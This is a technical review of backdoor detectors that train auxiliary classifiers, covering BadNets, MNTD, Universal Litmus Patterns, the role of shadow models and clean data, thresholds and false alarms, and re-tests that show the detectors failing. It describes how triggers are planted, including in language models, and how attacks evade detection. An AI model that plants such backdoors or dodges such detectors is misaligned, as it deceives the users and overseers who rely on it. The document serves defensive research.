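# Backdoor detectors that train auxiliary classifiers, and their dependence on clean and reference data

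## What backdoor detectors examine and what outside data they use

A backdoor (or trojan) is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as expected, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Many users download a model, buy it or pay a cloud service to train it, which gives whoever trained it or supplied some of the data a chance to plant a backdoor.

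One family of defences trains a second model, an auxiliary classifier, to tell backdoored models or triggered inputs from clean ones. The defender has to get training examples for this classifier from outside the suspect model, and their source affects its performance a good deal.

### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one of the earliest backdoored networks, which finds American road signs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs in some of the training photographs and changed the label to "speed limit". They left the rest of the training data unchanged.

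On clean test photographs, the resulting network had an average accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained honestly. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the network called it a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tested this network on ordinary photographs would have accepted it, and would not have noticed the loss of 0.7 percentage points without an honestly trained network for comparison.

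Besides adding a sticker, an attacker can create a trigger by blending a faint pattern into the whole image, warping the image slightly or shifting its colours. In a language model the trigger may be a word, a sentence structure, an instruction in the system prompt or a context such as a date.

### Models, inputs and training sets

A backdoor detector can examine a finished model, a single input or a training set. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) treats each type of detector as a function that returns yes or no, with different arguments for each type.

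Model-level detection examines the whole network to determine whether it contains a backdoor. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, prefer this level because a user needs to run the check only once, before deploying the model. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, give a stronger reason for self-driving cars, whose developers cannot wait for a stop sign carrying the trigger to appear on the road. The drawback is that the verdict applies to the whole model, so an operator must often either trust all of it or discard it, as Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuard*.

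Input-level detection checks whether a single input, such as a photograph or a query, carries a trigger. An operator can keep a doubtful model in service and set aside only the suspicious inputs. However, the check must be fast because it runs on every input, and it catches an attack only when the attacker uses it.

Dataset-level detection searches the training data for poisoned samples, such as the photographs with yellow squares in the road-sign case. Only someone who has the training data can do this. It also misses backdoors that an attacker inserts by altering the model's weights directly.

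The level at which a detector works determines what its auxiliary classifier learns from. An input-level classifier learns from individual inputs, which are easy to obtain, while a model-level classifier learns from entire models, each of which someone had to train. A model-level classifier is usually called a meta-classifier, and it takes as input a description of a whole model, such as its outputs or its weights.

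### The outside data a detector learns from

The easiest outside data to obtain is clean data, meaning samples that the defender trusts to contain no triggers. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and calls access to a clean holdout set a "standard assumption" of the field. Defenders vary widely in how much clean data they use and what they use it for. Some train a classifier on it, while the detector in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses between 20 and 100 clean samples, and only to set the score threshold for raising an alarm.

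Reference models are models that the defender knows to be clean or knows to be backdoored. Sometimes a third party supplies them. For example, TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, gave its contestants a labelled set of clean and backdoored models in each round. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the early image rounds came with about a thousand reference models. Some later rounds came with only one clean model and one backdoored model, because the organisers wanted detectors that needed fewer reference models. If nobody supplies reference models, the defender has to train them. Those trained to imitate the target model (the model under inspection) are called shadow models.

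The remaining kind of data is labelled triggered examples, which are inputs known to carry a trigger, alongside clean ones. An input-level classifier could learn the difference directly from these. But the defender does not know the attacker's trigger, so they must invent triggers or copy them from published attacks. Abad and colleagues object that a defence built on poisoned data would need access to every potential attack to be sure of working.

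Popovic and colleagues describe a developer who receives one model from a supplier and has only a few clean samples. The developer has no triggered inputs or other models to compare it with, and lacks the resources to train any. Because this rules out learning from examples, the method instead searches for a working trigger among broad types that the defender describes in advance. A data-free detector doesn't need even the clean samples.

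A claim that a detector "needs no training data" may mean only that it does not need the attacker's training data. It can still need other data to train reference models. Xu and colleagues compare their detector, MNTD, with earlier ones in a table, which correctly lists MNTD as needing clean data but no access to the training data. The defender never sees the target model's training data, but has to supply a small clean set, equal to 2% of the benchmark's training data in most of the experiments, and train 4,096 shadow models on it.

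Half of those shadow models are backdoored, so training them requires data and also an assumption about attacks, because someone has to choose which triggers to put in them. A defender who buys or downloads reference models still depends on the data and attacks that their trainer chose.

### How outside data can fail to match

Matched data comes from the same distribution as the target model's training data. Defenders often don't have matched data and must use other data instead. A distribution shift is a difference between the data and models used to train a detector and those it is later applied to. The shift can be in the inputs and classes, the architecture and training recipe, or the kind of attack.

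Suppose the defender of the American road-sign network has only photographs of Swedish signs. The shapes and colours differ, so reference models trained on them will respond differently to the same picture. The classes may differ too. Gu and colleagues used a Swedish dataset with five classes of sign, while the American one had three. A meta-classifier built to take three output scores per picture cannot accept the five scores from a model trained on the Swedish data.

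Reference models can share the target's training data and still differ from it in their layers, starting point or training settings. Reese and colleagues report that networks trained from scratch from different random starts end up with very different weights, while networks fine-tuned from a common parent stay close together, which made backdoors easier to find by examining the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, checks a suspect language model by comparing its weights with those of a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Two of six clean models set off false alarms, which Khilar attributes to a mismatch in training recipe. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor.

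A mismatch in the kind of attack is harder to repair, because the attacker chooses the attack. A classifier trained only on small patches may be used against a trigger that tints the entire image, as some of TrojAI's did. One trained only on attacks with a single target label may be used against an attack that shifts every class to the next. The defender can add more attacks to the training examples, but an attacker who reads the same literature can choose one that isn't among them. Researchers had considered an attacker who adapts to the defence for only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed.

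Published results probably understate all of this. In the same survey, more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. When the surveyors ran 16 defences, performance varied strongly with architecture and dataset. Many of those defences do not train auxiliary classifiers, so the finding is more a warning about how the field tests defences than a measurement of the detectors that do.

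### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An auxiliary classifier usually gives each model or input a suspicion score, and the defender flags everything above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored cases that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that are flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

Researchers often report a figure that avoids the choice of threshold. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC or ROC-AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With $m$ backdoored cases scoring $b_1,\dots,b_m$ and $n$ clean cases scoring $c_1,\dots,c_n$, and no ties,

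$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ with } b_i > c_j}{m\,n}.$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) prefers AUC to the false-positive rate at 95% detection, arguing that in practice nobody can set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of backdoor samples. This is a fair reason to compare detectors by AUC, but it is also a reason to be careful with AUC, because a defender still has to choose a threshold.

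Here is a hypothetical example of what can go wrong. A detector scores clean reference models between 0.10 and 0.30 and backdoored ones between 0.70 and 0.90, so the defender sensibly sets the threshold at 0.50. The detector is then used on models of a new architecture, for which all its scores are higher. Four clean models score 0.55, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68, and four backdoored ones score 0.81, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.95. The AUC is exactly 1 because the backdoored model has the higher score in all 16 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model.

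| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 |

The detector is useless at the threshold the defender chose because it flags every model. A threshold of 0.75 would fix this, but the defender can find that value only with some clean models of the new architecture.

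Real detectors have the same difficulty. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which covers detectors for prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules, warns that a threshold may miss its intended false-positive rate when the harmless data differs from the data used to set it. Wen and colleagues found that a change in the kind of query made their backdoor monitor's threshold unreliable but left its underlying signal intact. They recommend continually resetting the threshold on recent traffic, which assumes that most of that traffic is clean. TrojAI at first graded detectors on the probabilities they gave, and teams spent much of their time adjusting those probabilities to avoid heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The programme later made AUC its main measure, which better tested whether a detector could separate backdoored models from clean ones but allowed a team to rank first without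 a usable threshold.

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Assume, purely for the arithmetic, that 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models there are 100 backdoored ones, of which it catches 95. There are 99,900 clean ones, of which it flags 4,995. The share of flagged models that are really backdoored is

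$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%.$$

More than 98 of every 100 alarms are false, so an alarm alone is not enough reason to discard a model. The detector is still useful, because a flagged model is about 19 times as likely to be backdoored as one picked at random, and a model that passes has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being backdoored.

The same detector would look far better on a typical benchmark, where backdoors are more common. TrojAI's organisers built 19,264 models for its rounds and put backdoors in about half. At that rate, 95% of the models the detector flags would be backdoored. Xu and colleagues say most models people receive are benign. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the TrojAI programme even with balanced sets, often because detectors mistook a network's ordinary errors for a backdoor.

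Getting a low enough false-positive rate takes more clean examples than many studies have. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests detectors on LoRA adapters, small add-on sets of weights that adapt a language model to a task. It sets its threshold at the lowest value that flags none of four clean adapters, and cautions that the result describes those four and not clean adapters in general. If a fifth clean adapter comes from the same source, it has a 1 in 5 chance of outscoring the other four, so a threshold just above the highest of four clean scores has an expected false-positive rate of 20%. With $n$ clean examples, the expected rate is $1/(n+1)$. A defender could set the threshold higher, in the gap below the backdoored scores, but this assumes the next attack will leave the same gap.

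If 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.1% before half of the alarms are real. Setting a threshold that strict by this method requires 999 clean examples. These are photographs for an input-level detector, but for a model-level detector they are whole models, which must be close enough to the target in data, architecture and training recipe for their scores to be comparable.

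## MNTD: a classifier trained on small imitation models

In 2019, Xu and colleagues first posted Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a detector that uses whole networks as training examples. The defender uses a small clean dataset to train a few thousand small shadow models, plants backdoors in half of them, and trains a meta-classifier to tell the two halves apart. The meta-classifier can then check any number of target models built for the same task.

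MNTD only requires the defender to send inputs to the target model and read the score it gives each class, without seeing its weights. Xu and colleagues intended it for operators of online model stores who vet uploads, or for customers with too little data to train a good model. Most tests of MNTD date from 2019 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are very small by today's standards, so its accuracy on current models could be quite different.

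### Shadow models with random backdoors

The clean shadow models all learn from the same small dataset and differ only in their random starting weights. The defender doesn't know which attack to imitate, so Xu and colleagues gave each backdoored shadow model its own randomly drawn attack, a procedure they called jumbo learning. For each model, the defender randomly picks the trigger's shape, position, pattern, and transparency, the label it should produce, and the share of the training data to poison. The defender then makes triggered copies of that share of the images, changes their labels, and trains the model on the clean images and the copies.

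A single formula turns a clean image $\mathbf{x}$ into a triggered image $\mathbf{x}'$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = (1-\mathbf{m})\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{m}\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{t} + \alpha\,\mathbf{x}\big)$$

The mask $\mathbf{m}$ is 1 for pixels inside the trigger and 0 outside it. The pattern $\mathbf{t}$ gives the trigger's brightness at each pixel, and $\alpha$ is the share of the original image that shows through. For example, a pixel might have brightness 0.20, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), while the trigger pattern's brightness there is 0.90.

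| Case | $m$ | $\alpha$ | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel outside the trigger | 0 | any | 0.20 |
| Opaque patch | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| See-through patch | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.305 |

For images, the trigger in about 80% of the backdoored shadow models was a square patch, 2 to 5 pixels wide, at a random position. A quarter of these patches were opaque, and the rest let 50% to 80% of the original image show through. In the other 20% of the models, the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image. The share of poisoned data ranged from 5% to 50%.

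The same formula works for sound, where the mask marks a stretch of time instead of an area. But it cannot describe every trigger. For example, a trigger that warps the image has no fixed pattern $\mathbf{t}$ to add. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that defenders add new kinds of attack to the random draw as they appear.

### Tuned queries

A meta-classifier needs a fixed-length description of each network. MNTD gets one by feeding the network $k$ chosen inputs, called queries, and joining the outputs end to end. For a network $f_i$ and queries $X = \{\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_k\}$, the description is

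$$\mathcal{R}_i(X) = \big[\,f_i(\mathbf{x}_1)\,\|\,f_i(\mathbf{x}_2)\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,f_i(\mathbf{x}_k)\,\big],$$

where $\|$ means joining two lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues used 10 queries. A network that sorts images into 10 classes gives 10 scores per query, so the description has 10 × 10 = 100 numbers. The network they used for handwritten digits has about 281,000 weights, so this is a very short summary.

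The choice of queries therefore matters a lot, because random ones may miss the difference between a backdoored network and a clean one. MNTD starts with random noise as its queries and adjusts them while it trains the meta-classifier. With $N$ shadow models, and a label $b_i$ that is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the defender solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,X}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\text{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta),\,b_i\big).$$

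META is the meta-classifier, a two-layer neural network with weights $\theta$ that outputs one suspicion score. The loss $L$ grows as the score moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the weights and the queries together to minimise $L$. Changing a pixel in a query changes the shadow models' outputs, and therefore the suspicion scores and the loss. These steps are differentiable, so the defender can compute which way to move each pixel to reduce the loss.

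This calculation needs the shadow models' weights, which the defender has. From the target model, the defender needs only the outputs on the 10 tuned queries. When Xu and colleagues left the queries untuned, AUC fell by up to 30 percentage points on one task.

Text inputs are harder to tune because words can't be changed by small amounts. For the film-review classifier, MNTD instead tunes word embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent words, and feeds them directly into the target model. This requires access to the target's embedding layer, so MNTD is not purely query-based for text.

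### Results with matched data

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), spoken commands, Irish electricity-meter readings and film reviews. They gave the attacker a random half of each training set and the defender a separate 2%. For CIFAR-10, the attacker had 25,000 images and the defender had 1,000. The defender trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models, plus 256 of each for validation. The test set had 256 clean target models and 256 backdoored models for each type of trigger.

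The table gives AUC as a percentage, so 50% is chance. It also gives the accuracy of the clean shadow and target models on their own tasks, except for electricity, where it gives AUC. The last column shows results for a version of MNTD trained only on clean shadow models.

| Task | Trigger | Shadow models' accuracy | Target models' accuracy | MNTD | Clean-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Patch | 95.1% | 98.5% | 99.77% | 61.63% |
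| MNIST | Blended | 95.1% | 98.5% | 99.99% | 50% or less |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 39.3% | 61.3% | 91.95% | 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 39.3% | 61.3% | 95.45% | 73.77% |
| Spoken commands | Patch | 66.0% | 83.4% | 99.90% | 87.45% |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 66.0% | 83.4% | 99.83% | 85.91% |
| Electricity | Patch | 79.7% | 95.9% | 98.10% | 94.36% |
| Electricity | Blended | 79.7% | 95.9% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
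| Film reviews | Inserted words | 72.6% | 74.7% | 89.23% | 50% or less |

The full version averages 97%. The shadow models were often poor imitations (on CIFAR-10 they classified only 39% of the photographs correctly), but the meta-classifier trained on them still ranked the target models well. However, the test was fairly easy, because almost the same random process generated the attacks on the target models and the attacks on the shadow models, although the researchers made sure that no exact setting appeared in both.

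MNTD takes much longer to prepare than to run. On MNIST, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds, for a total of nearly 14 hours with 4,096 shadow models. Checking a target model then took about 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse, an earlier detector that searches for the smallest trigger that works for each class, took 57 seconds per model and needed no such preparation. At those speeds, MNTD saves time only after about 860 models for the same task, so it could suit a busy model store but not a customer with one model to check.

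### Fewer shadow models and clean-only training

The defender can reduce training time by using fewer shadow models. Xu and colleagues tried smaller sets on the patch triggers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and got good results with 128 clean and 128 backdoored models, a sixteenth of the full number. Training these takes about 50 minutes at 12 seconds per model. AUC kept rising as they added more models.

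BProm, a later detector described in *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), needs far fewer shadow models than MNTD. It learns an adjustment to input images that lets a network classify pictures from a second, unrelated dataset. Backdoored networks adapt less well to the new task, and a meta-classifier learns to recognise this from shadow models. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, AUC was 0.667 with 2 shadow models, 0.874 with 10 and 1.000 with 20. The test covered only 30 clean and 30 backdoored models per attack, and AUC fell to about 0.61 when the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data. The 20 shadow models were larger than MNTD's and took nearly 5 hours to train. The defender needs the second dataset as well as a clean sample from the first.

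A defender who trains only clean shadow models does not have to guess the attack. Xu and colleagues built this version with a one-class neural network, which learns a boundary around the clean examples and treats anything outside it as suspicious. It matched the full version on blended triggers in the electricity data, but it did no better than chance on blended triggers in MNIST and on film reviews. The researchers had no explanation for this and left it to future work.

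Xu and colleagues visualized the tuned queries, which looked like ordinary digits in the clean-only version but showed small local patterns in the full version. They suspected that the full version had adapted its queries to the small patches in most of its backdoored shadow models. If so, much of MNTD's accuracy depends on the attack examples that the defender supplies, and clean data alone would not be enough.

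### Attacks the defender did not sample

Xu and colleagues tested whether MNTD detects attacks unlike those in its training set. They tried triggers with new shapes, such as an apple, a heart and a watermark, which covered many more pixels than the patches sampled for training. AUC was between 97% and 99.9% on MNIST and between 89% and 98% on CIFAR-10. They also tried backdoors that shift every class to the next one, whereas each attack sampled for training had a single target label. AUC was above 98% on the three tasks where this attack worked.

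Two other attacks plant the backdoor without poisoning the original training set. In a parameter attack, the attacker works out an effective trigger from a finished network's weights, then retrains the network. In a latent attack, the backdoor stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the network for a new task. MNTD's AUC against these attacks was at least 92.8% on both image datasets.

On CIFAR-10, MNTD detected the parameter attack (98.9%) and the class-shifting attack (98.6%) better than the patch attacks it had trained on (92.0%). So the meta-classifier responds to something broader than the sampled triggers. That could be the backdoor itself, or some other difference in how the clean and backdoored networks were produced.

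An attacker who knew MNTD's meta-classifier and its queries could always evade detection, but a randomised version kept AUCs of about 76% to 97% against such an attacker.

### Replacing the clean data

In all of these tests, the defender's clean data came from the same source as the target model's training data. Xu and colleagues also tested MNTD with clean data from other datasets. For the MNIST targets, they trained the shadow models on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, and enlarged its images from 16 × 16 to 28 × 28 pixels. For the CIFAR-10 targets, they used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs, and shrank the images to 32 × 32.

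They had to pick ten TinyImageNet classes by hand to stand in for the ten in CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has no aeroplanes or horses, so they used rockets and camels. They then ran the new meta-classifiers on the same target models as before.

| Target models | Trigger | AUC with matched data | Substitute data | AUC with substitute | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Patch | 99.77% | USPS | 98.82% | −0.95 |
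| MNIST | Blended | 99.99% | USPS | 99.57% | −0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 91.95% | TinyImageNet | 83.41% | −8.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 95.45% | TinyImageNet | 93.78% | −1.67 |

The USPS result is encouraging because MNTD lost less than a point, even though the substitute shadow models correctly classified only 81.6% of MNIST digits, compared with 95.1% for the matched ones. The CIFAR-10 patch result is more concerning, since the share of pairs in which the clean model outscored the backdoored one roughly doubled, from 8% to 17%.

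The comparison probably understates how much a mismatch hurts detection, because the substitute datasets were larger. The defender had 1,200 matched MNIST images or 1,000 matched CIFAR-10 images, while USPS has 7,291 training images and ten TinyImageNet classes have 5,000. Xu and colleagues appear to have used all of them, which would give the substitute shadow models five or six times as much data. They did not report a test with equal amounts, so it is hard to tell how much the extra data offset the mismatch.

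The substitute datasets were also similar to the originals, with ten corresponding classes in each pair, and the shadow models had the same architecture as the targets. A defender whose task has no similar public dataset would get worse detection results than these.

### Architectures missing from the training set

A defender who can only query a model may not know its architecture. To test this case, Xu and colleagues used photographs of dogs and cats from ImageNet and six image networks, including ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. They trained the meta-classifier on shadow models of five architectures and tested it on models of the sixth, holding out each architecture in turn. The defender had 10% of the training data instead of 2%, because these larger networks are harder to train.

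| Architecture left out | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25% |
| DenseNet-169 | 82.03% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.98% |
| GoogLeNet | 85.94% |
| MobileNet v2 | 87.89% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.84% |

These AUCs are well above chance but clearly lower than most of those for known architectures. Each comes from only 16 clean and 16 backdoored target models, so the ranking of the architectures means little. To save time, Xu and colleagues trained 64 shadow models per architecture, and they expected more to help. They did not test the same networks with a detector that had seen their architecture in training, so part of the drop may come from the harder task and the smaller number of shadow models.

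### Re-tests by other researchers

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) independently got similar results on a very different kind of data. It tested MNTD on a classifier that uses 10,000 features of each Android app to separate malware from harmless software. The researchers used MNTD's original code, asked its developers how to configure it, and trained 2,304 shadow models of each kind. Their first backdoor made the classifier label any malware carrying the trigger as harmless. MNTD detected it with an AUC of 0.960, or 0.836 without query tuning. The shadow models' triggers came from the same group of features as the real one, which gave the defender some help.

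The researchers then tried a backdoor that protects only one family of malware, as a malware author might want for their own programs. The attack poisoned between 0.1% and 0.2% of the training data, far below the 5% minimum in MNTD's original sampling. MNTD's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, close to chance. In a later version of the attack, built from real app code, the researchers told the defender exactly which features the attacker could use, but MNTD still did no better than chance.

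*An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports a similar split. With 2,048 shadow models of each kind, MNTD flagged every model with an older, ordinary backdoor and none with the paper's new one. The new attack alternates between two kinds of retraining, which may make the backdoored network behave more like a clean one.

### The missing threshold

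A defender with one model to check needs a threshold, but Xu and colleagues did not state one in their paper. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found that the published code used the median score of the test models as the threshold. A defender cannot do this with a single model. With a larger batch, a median threshold flags about half of the models whether or not they have backdoors, so it suits only a test set in which half of them do.

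Qiu and colleagues instead set the threshold at the median score of the shadow models, which the defender does have. They trained five meta-classifiers for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10, and tested each on equal numbers of clean and backdoored target models. Accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5%, no better than chance. As a group, the target models scored much higher than the shadow models. For one MNIST meta-classifier, the threshold was −4.69, while the median score of the target models was about 16.

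This matches the hypothetical detector that has a perfect AUC but flags every model. The meta-classifier still ranked most backdoored target models above most clean ones, but nearly all the models, backdoored and clean, scored on the same side of the threshold.

The same problem appeared with fully trained networks, where the ranking also failed. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) tested MNTD on 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks. All used VGG16, a standard image architecture much larger than MNTD's shadow models. The threshold was the shadow models' median score, and five meta-classifiers decided by majority vote. Almost every network, clean or backdoored, scored above the threshold and was flagged, so MNTD's accuracy was 50%.

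MNTD's AUC in that test was 49.6% before the researchers compressed the backdoored networks to a lower numerical precision and 46.5% afterwards. Only the second figure is a fair measure of MNTD, because this backdoor stays dormant until someone compresses the network. An AUC of 46.5% is no better than chance, so no choice of threshold would have made the detector useful. The two papers share several authors, so their results should count as evidence from one research group.

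### Whether weak shadow models are to blame

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the meta-classifier was partly measuring how well trained a network is. To test this, they kept the same shadow models and meta-classifier but changed how they trained the target models. The original targets had trained for 4 epochs, or passes through the training data. When they trained the clean CIFAR-10 targets for 8 epochs instead, AUC for patch triggers fell from 96% to about 50%.

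AUC also fell when the clean targets had more training data, or when they trained in smaller batches and so updated their weights more often. It fell too when the backdoored targets trained for less time, dropping to about 65% for blended triggers after a single epoch. A network's suspicion score rose with the amount of training it received.

The researchers then trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG11 networks on all of the CIFAR-10 training data. With 50 epochs for both groups, AUC was 43.2%. When they trained the clean networks for 100 epochs and left the backdoored ones at 50, AUC fell to 13.3%. This means the detector rated the clean network as more likely to be backdoored in about 87% of clean-backdoored pairs, so its scores strongly reflected differences in training rather than the presence of a backdoor.

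MNTD's failure likely involves the logits that its meta-classifier takes as input in the published code. Logits are the raw class scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. They tend to grow as training continues, and Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to MNTD's sensitivity to their average size. A meta-classifier trained only on the smaller logits of briefly trained networks could easily treat larger ones as a sign of a backdoor.

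So weakly trained shadow models do seem to explain much of the failure, but their low accuracy is probably not the main reason. On CIFAR-10, MNTD worked even though the shadow models were 22 percentage points less accurate than the original targets. Both sets of networks had, however, received the same amount of training. In the settings that Qiu and colleagues list from the code, each clean shadow model trains for 100 epochs on 1,000 images, and each clean target for 4 epochs on 25,000 images. With batches of 100, each network gets 1,000 weight updates. Doubling the targets' epochs raised their total to 2,000, twice that of the shadow models.

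Backdoored networks also got somewhat more training than clean ones. Xu and colleagues describe adding triggered copies of images to a shadow model's training set without removing the clean images. This gives a backdoored shadow model 5% to 50% more images per epoch, so it gets 1,050 to 1,500 updates, compared with 1,000 for a clean one. The meta-classifier could have learned to detect this difference in training instead of the backdoor.

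The classifier can't have learned only the amount of training, though. Clean targets trained for 8 epochs get 2,000 updates, more than any of the backdoored ones. If the score depended on training alone, the clean models would nearly always have scored higher, and AUC would have been close to zero. It was about 50%, which suggests that the backdoor still raised the score and the clean models' extra training cancelled this out. The Android result is also evidence that the classifier detects a real backdoor signal, at least when the defender and attacker use similar training recipes.

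The original CIFAR-10 targets were also undertrained, classifying only 61% of photographs correctly. Qiu and colleagues trained deeper networks to 93–95% accuracy on the same dataset. Few people would download a model this inaccurate when much better ones exist, so the published AUCs were measured on targets that a defender would rarely encounter.

A defender could try to fix this by training shadow models for many lengths of time, just as jumbo learning uses many triggers. The meta-classifier would then be less likely to mistake long training for a backdoor. But this would add to the 14 hours of preparation, and a network trained longer on only 1,000 images may memorise them instead of becoming more like a well-trained target. More clean data would help, although a defender with enough of it could train their own model and would not need the suspect one.

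Better reference models do not always make MNTD accurate. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition whose organisers gave contestants labelled clean and backdoored networks. These came from the same datasets, architectures and attacks as the test networks, so defenders did not have to rely on weak imitations. The organisers made the backdoors harder to find by starting from clean networks and penalising changes that made the backdoored versions look different. MNTD, which they ran as a baseline, had an AUC of 63.4%, while the winning team reached 99.98%. The winners could examine the networks' weights, which MNTD does not use.

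## Universal Litmus Patterns and ArcGen: new architectures and new classes

Defenders seldom choose the architecture or classes of a model someone else built, so their detector has to work on networks unlike its reference models. MNTD did fairly well on architectures missing from its training set, but only in a very small test. Universal Litmus Patterns, a detector from the same year, did poorly in later tests on collections of models with mixed architectures. ArcGen, which appeared in December 2025, is an attempt to fix this weakness in both.

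### Optimised test images

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, arrived at nearly the same method as MNTD. The defender starts with a collection of networks labelled clean or backdoored, and optimises a few input images so that a network's outputs on them reveal which kind it is. These images are the litmus patterns. As in MNTD, the defender joins the outputs for all $k$ patterns end to end into one description $\mathcal{R}_i(X)$ of network $i$, and tunes the patterns and a classifier $h$ together:

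$$\min_{h,\,X}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(h(\mathcal{R}_i(X)),\,b_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{TV}(\mathbf{x}_j)$$

Here $h$ is a softmax classifier, which is simpler than MNTD's two-layer network. It computes one weighted sum for "clean" and one for "backdoored", then converts them into probabilities. The total variation, TV, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 has a total variation of 0.7, while 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 has 2.1, so this term favours smooth patterns over speckled ones.

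Ten patterns yield 430 numbers for a road-sign network with 43 classes. Kolouri and colleagues also tried reducing these to 43, either by averaging the outputs over the patterns or by keeping only the highest score for each class, but neither method worked better than keeping all 430.

They suspect that each pattern turns into a collage of many triggers, so that a backdoored network is likely to react to some part of it. This may be only partly right, because *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024), which tunes input images to predict other properties of networks, suggests that such images work partly because of their low-level structure and need not show anything recognisable. It also finds that other images work better than those tuned in the usual way.

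### Reference models from the target's own dataset

Kolouri and colleagues say that their method needs neither the training data nor any tests on clean data. This is true when the defender checks a model, since the only inputs are the patterns, but the reference models must first be trained on data. The researchers trained about 2,000 networks for most datasets (1,000 for CIFAR-10), half of them backdoored, and divided each collection into reference models and test models. They describe no division of the images between attacker and defender, so both sets of networks appear to have learned from the same data. MNTD's defender had only a separate 2% of the data, so Universal Litmus Patterns had better-matched data than MNTD.

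The table gives AUCs for the patterns and for five random-noise images with a classifier trained on the outputs. GTSRB is a dataset of German road sign images.

| Dataset and network | 5 noise images | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
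| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Checking a GTSRB network took about 20 milliseconds. The researchers' own version of Neural Cleanse took about 30 minutes and had an AUC of 0.74 on the VGG-like GTSRB networks.

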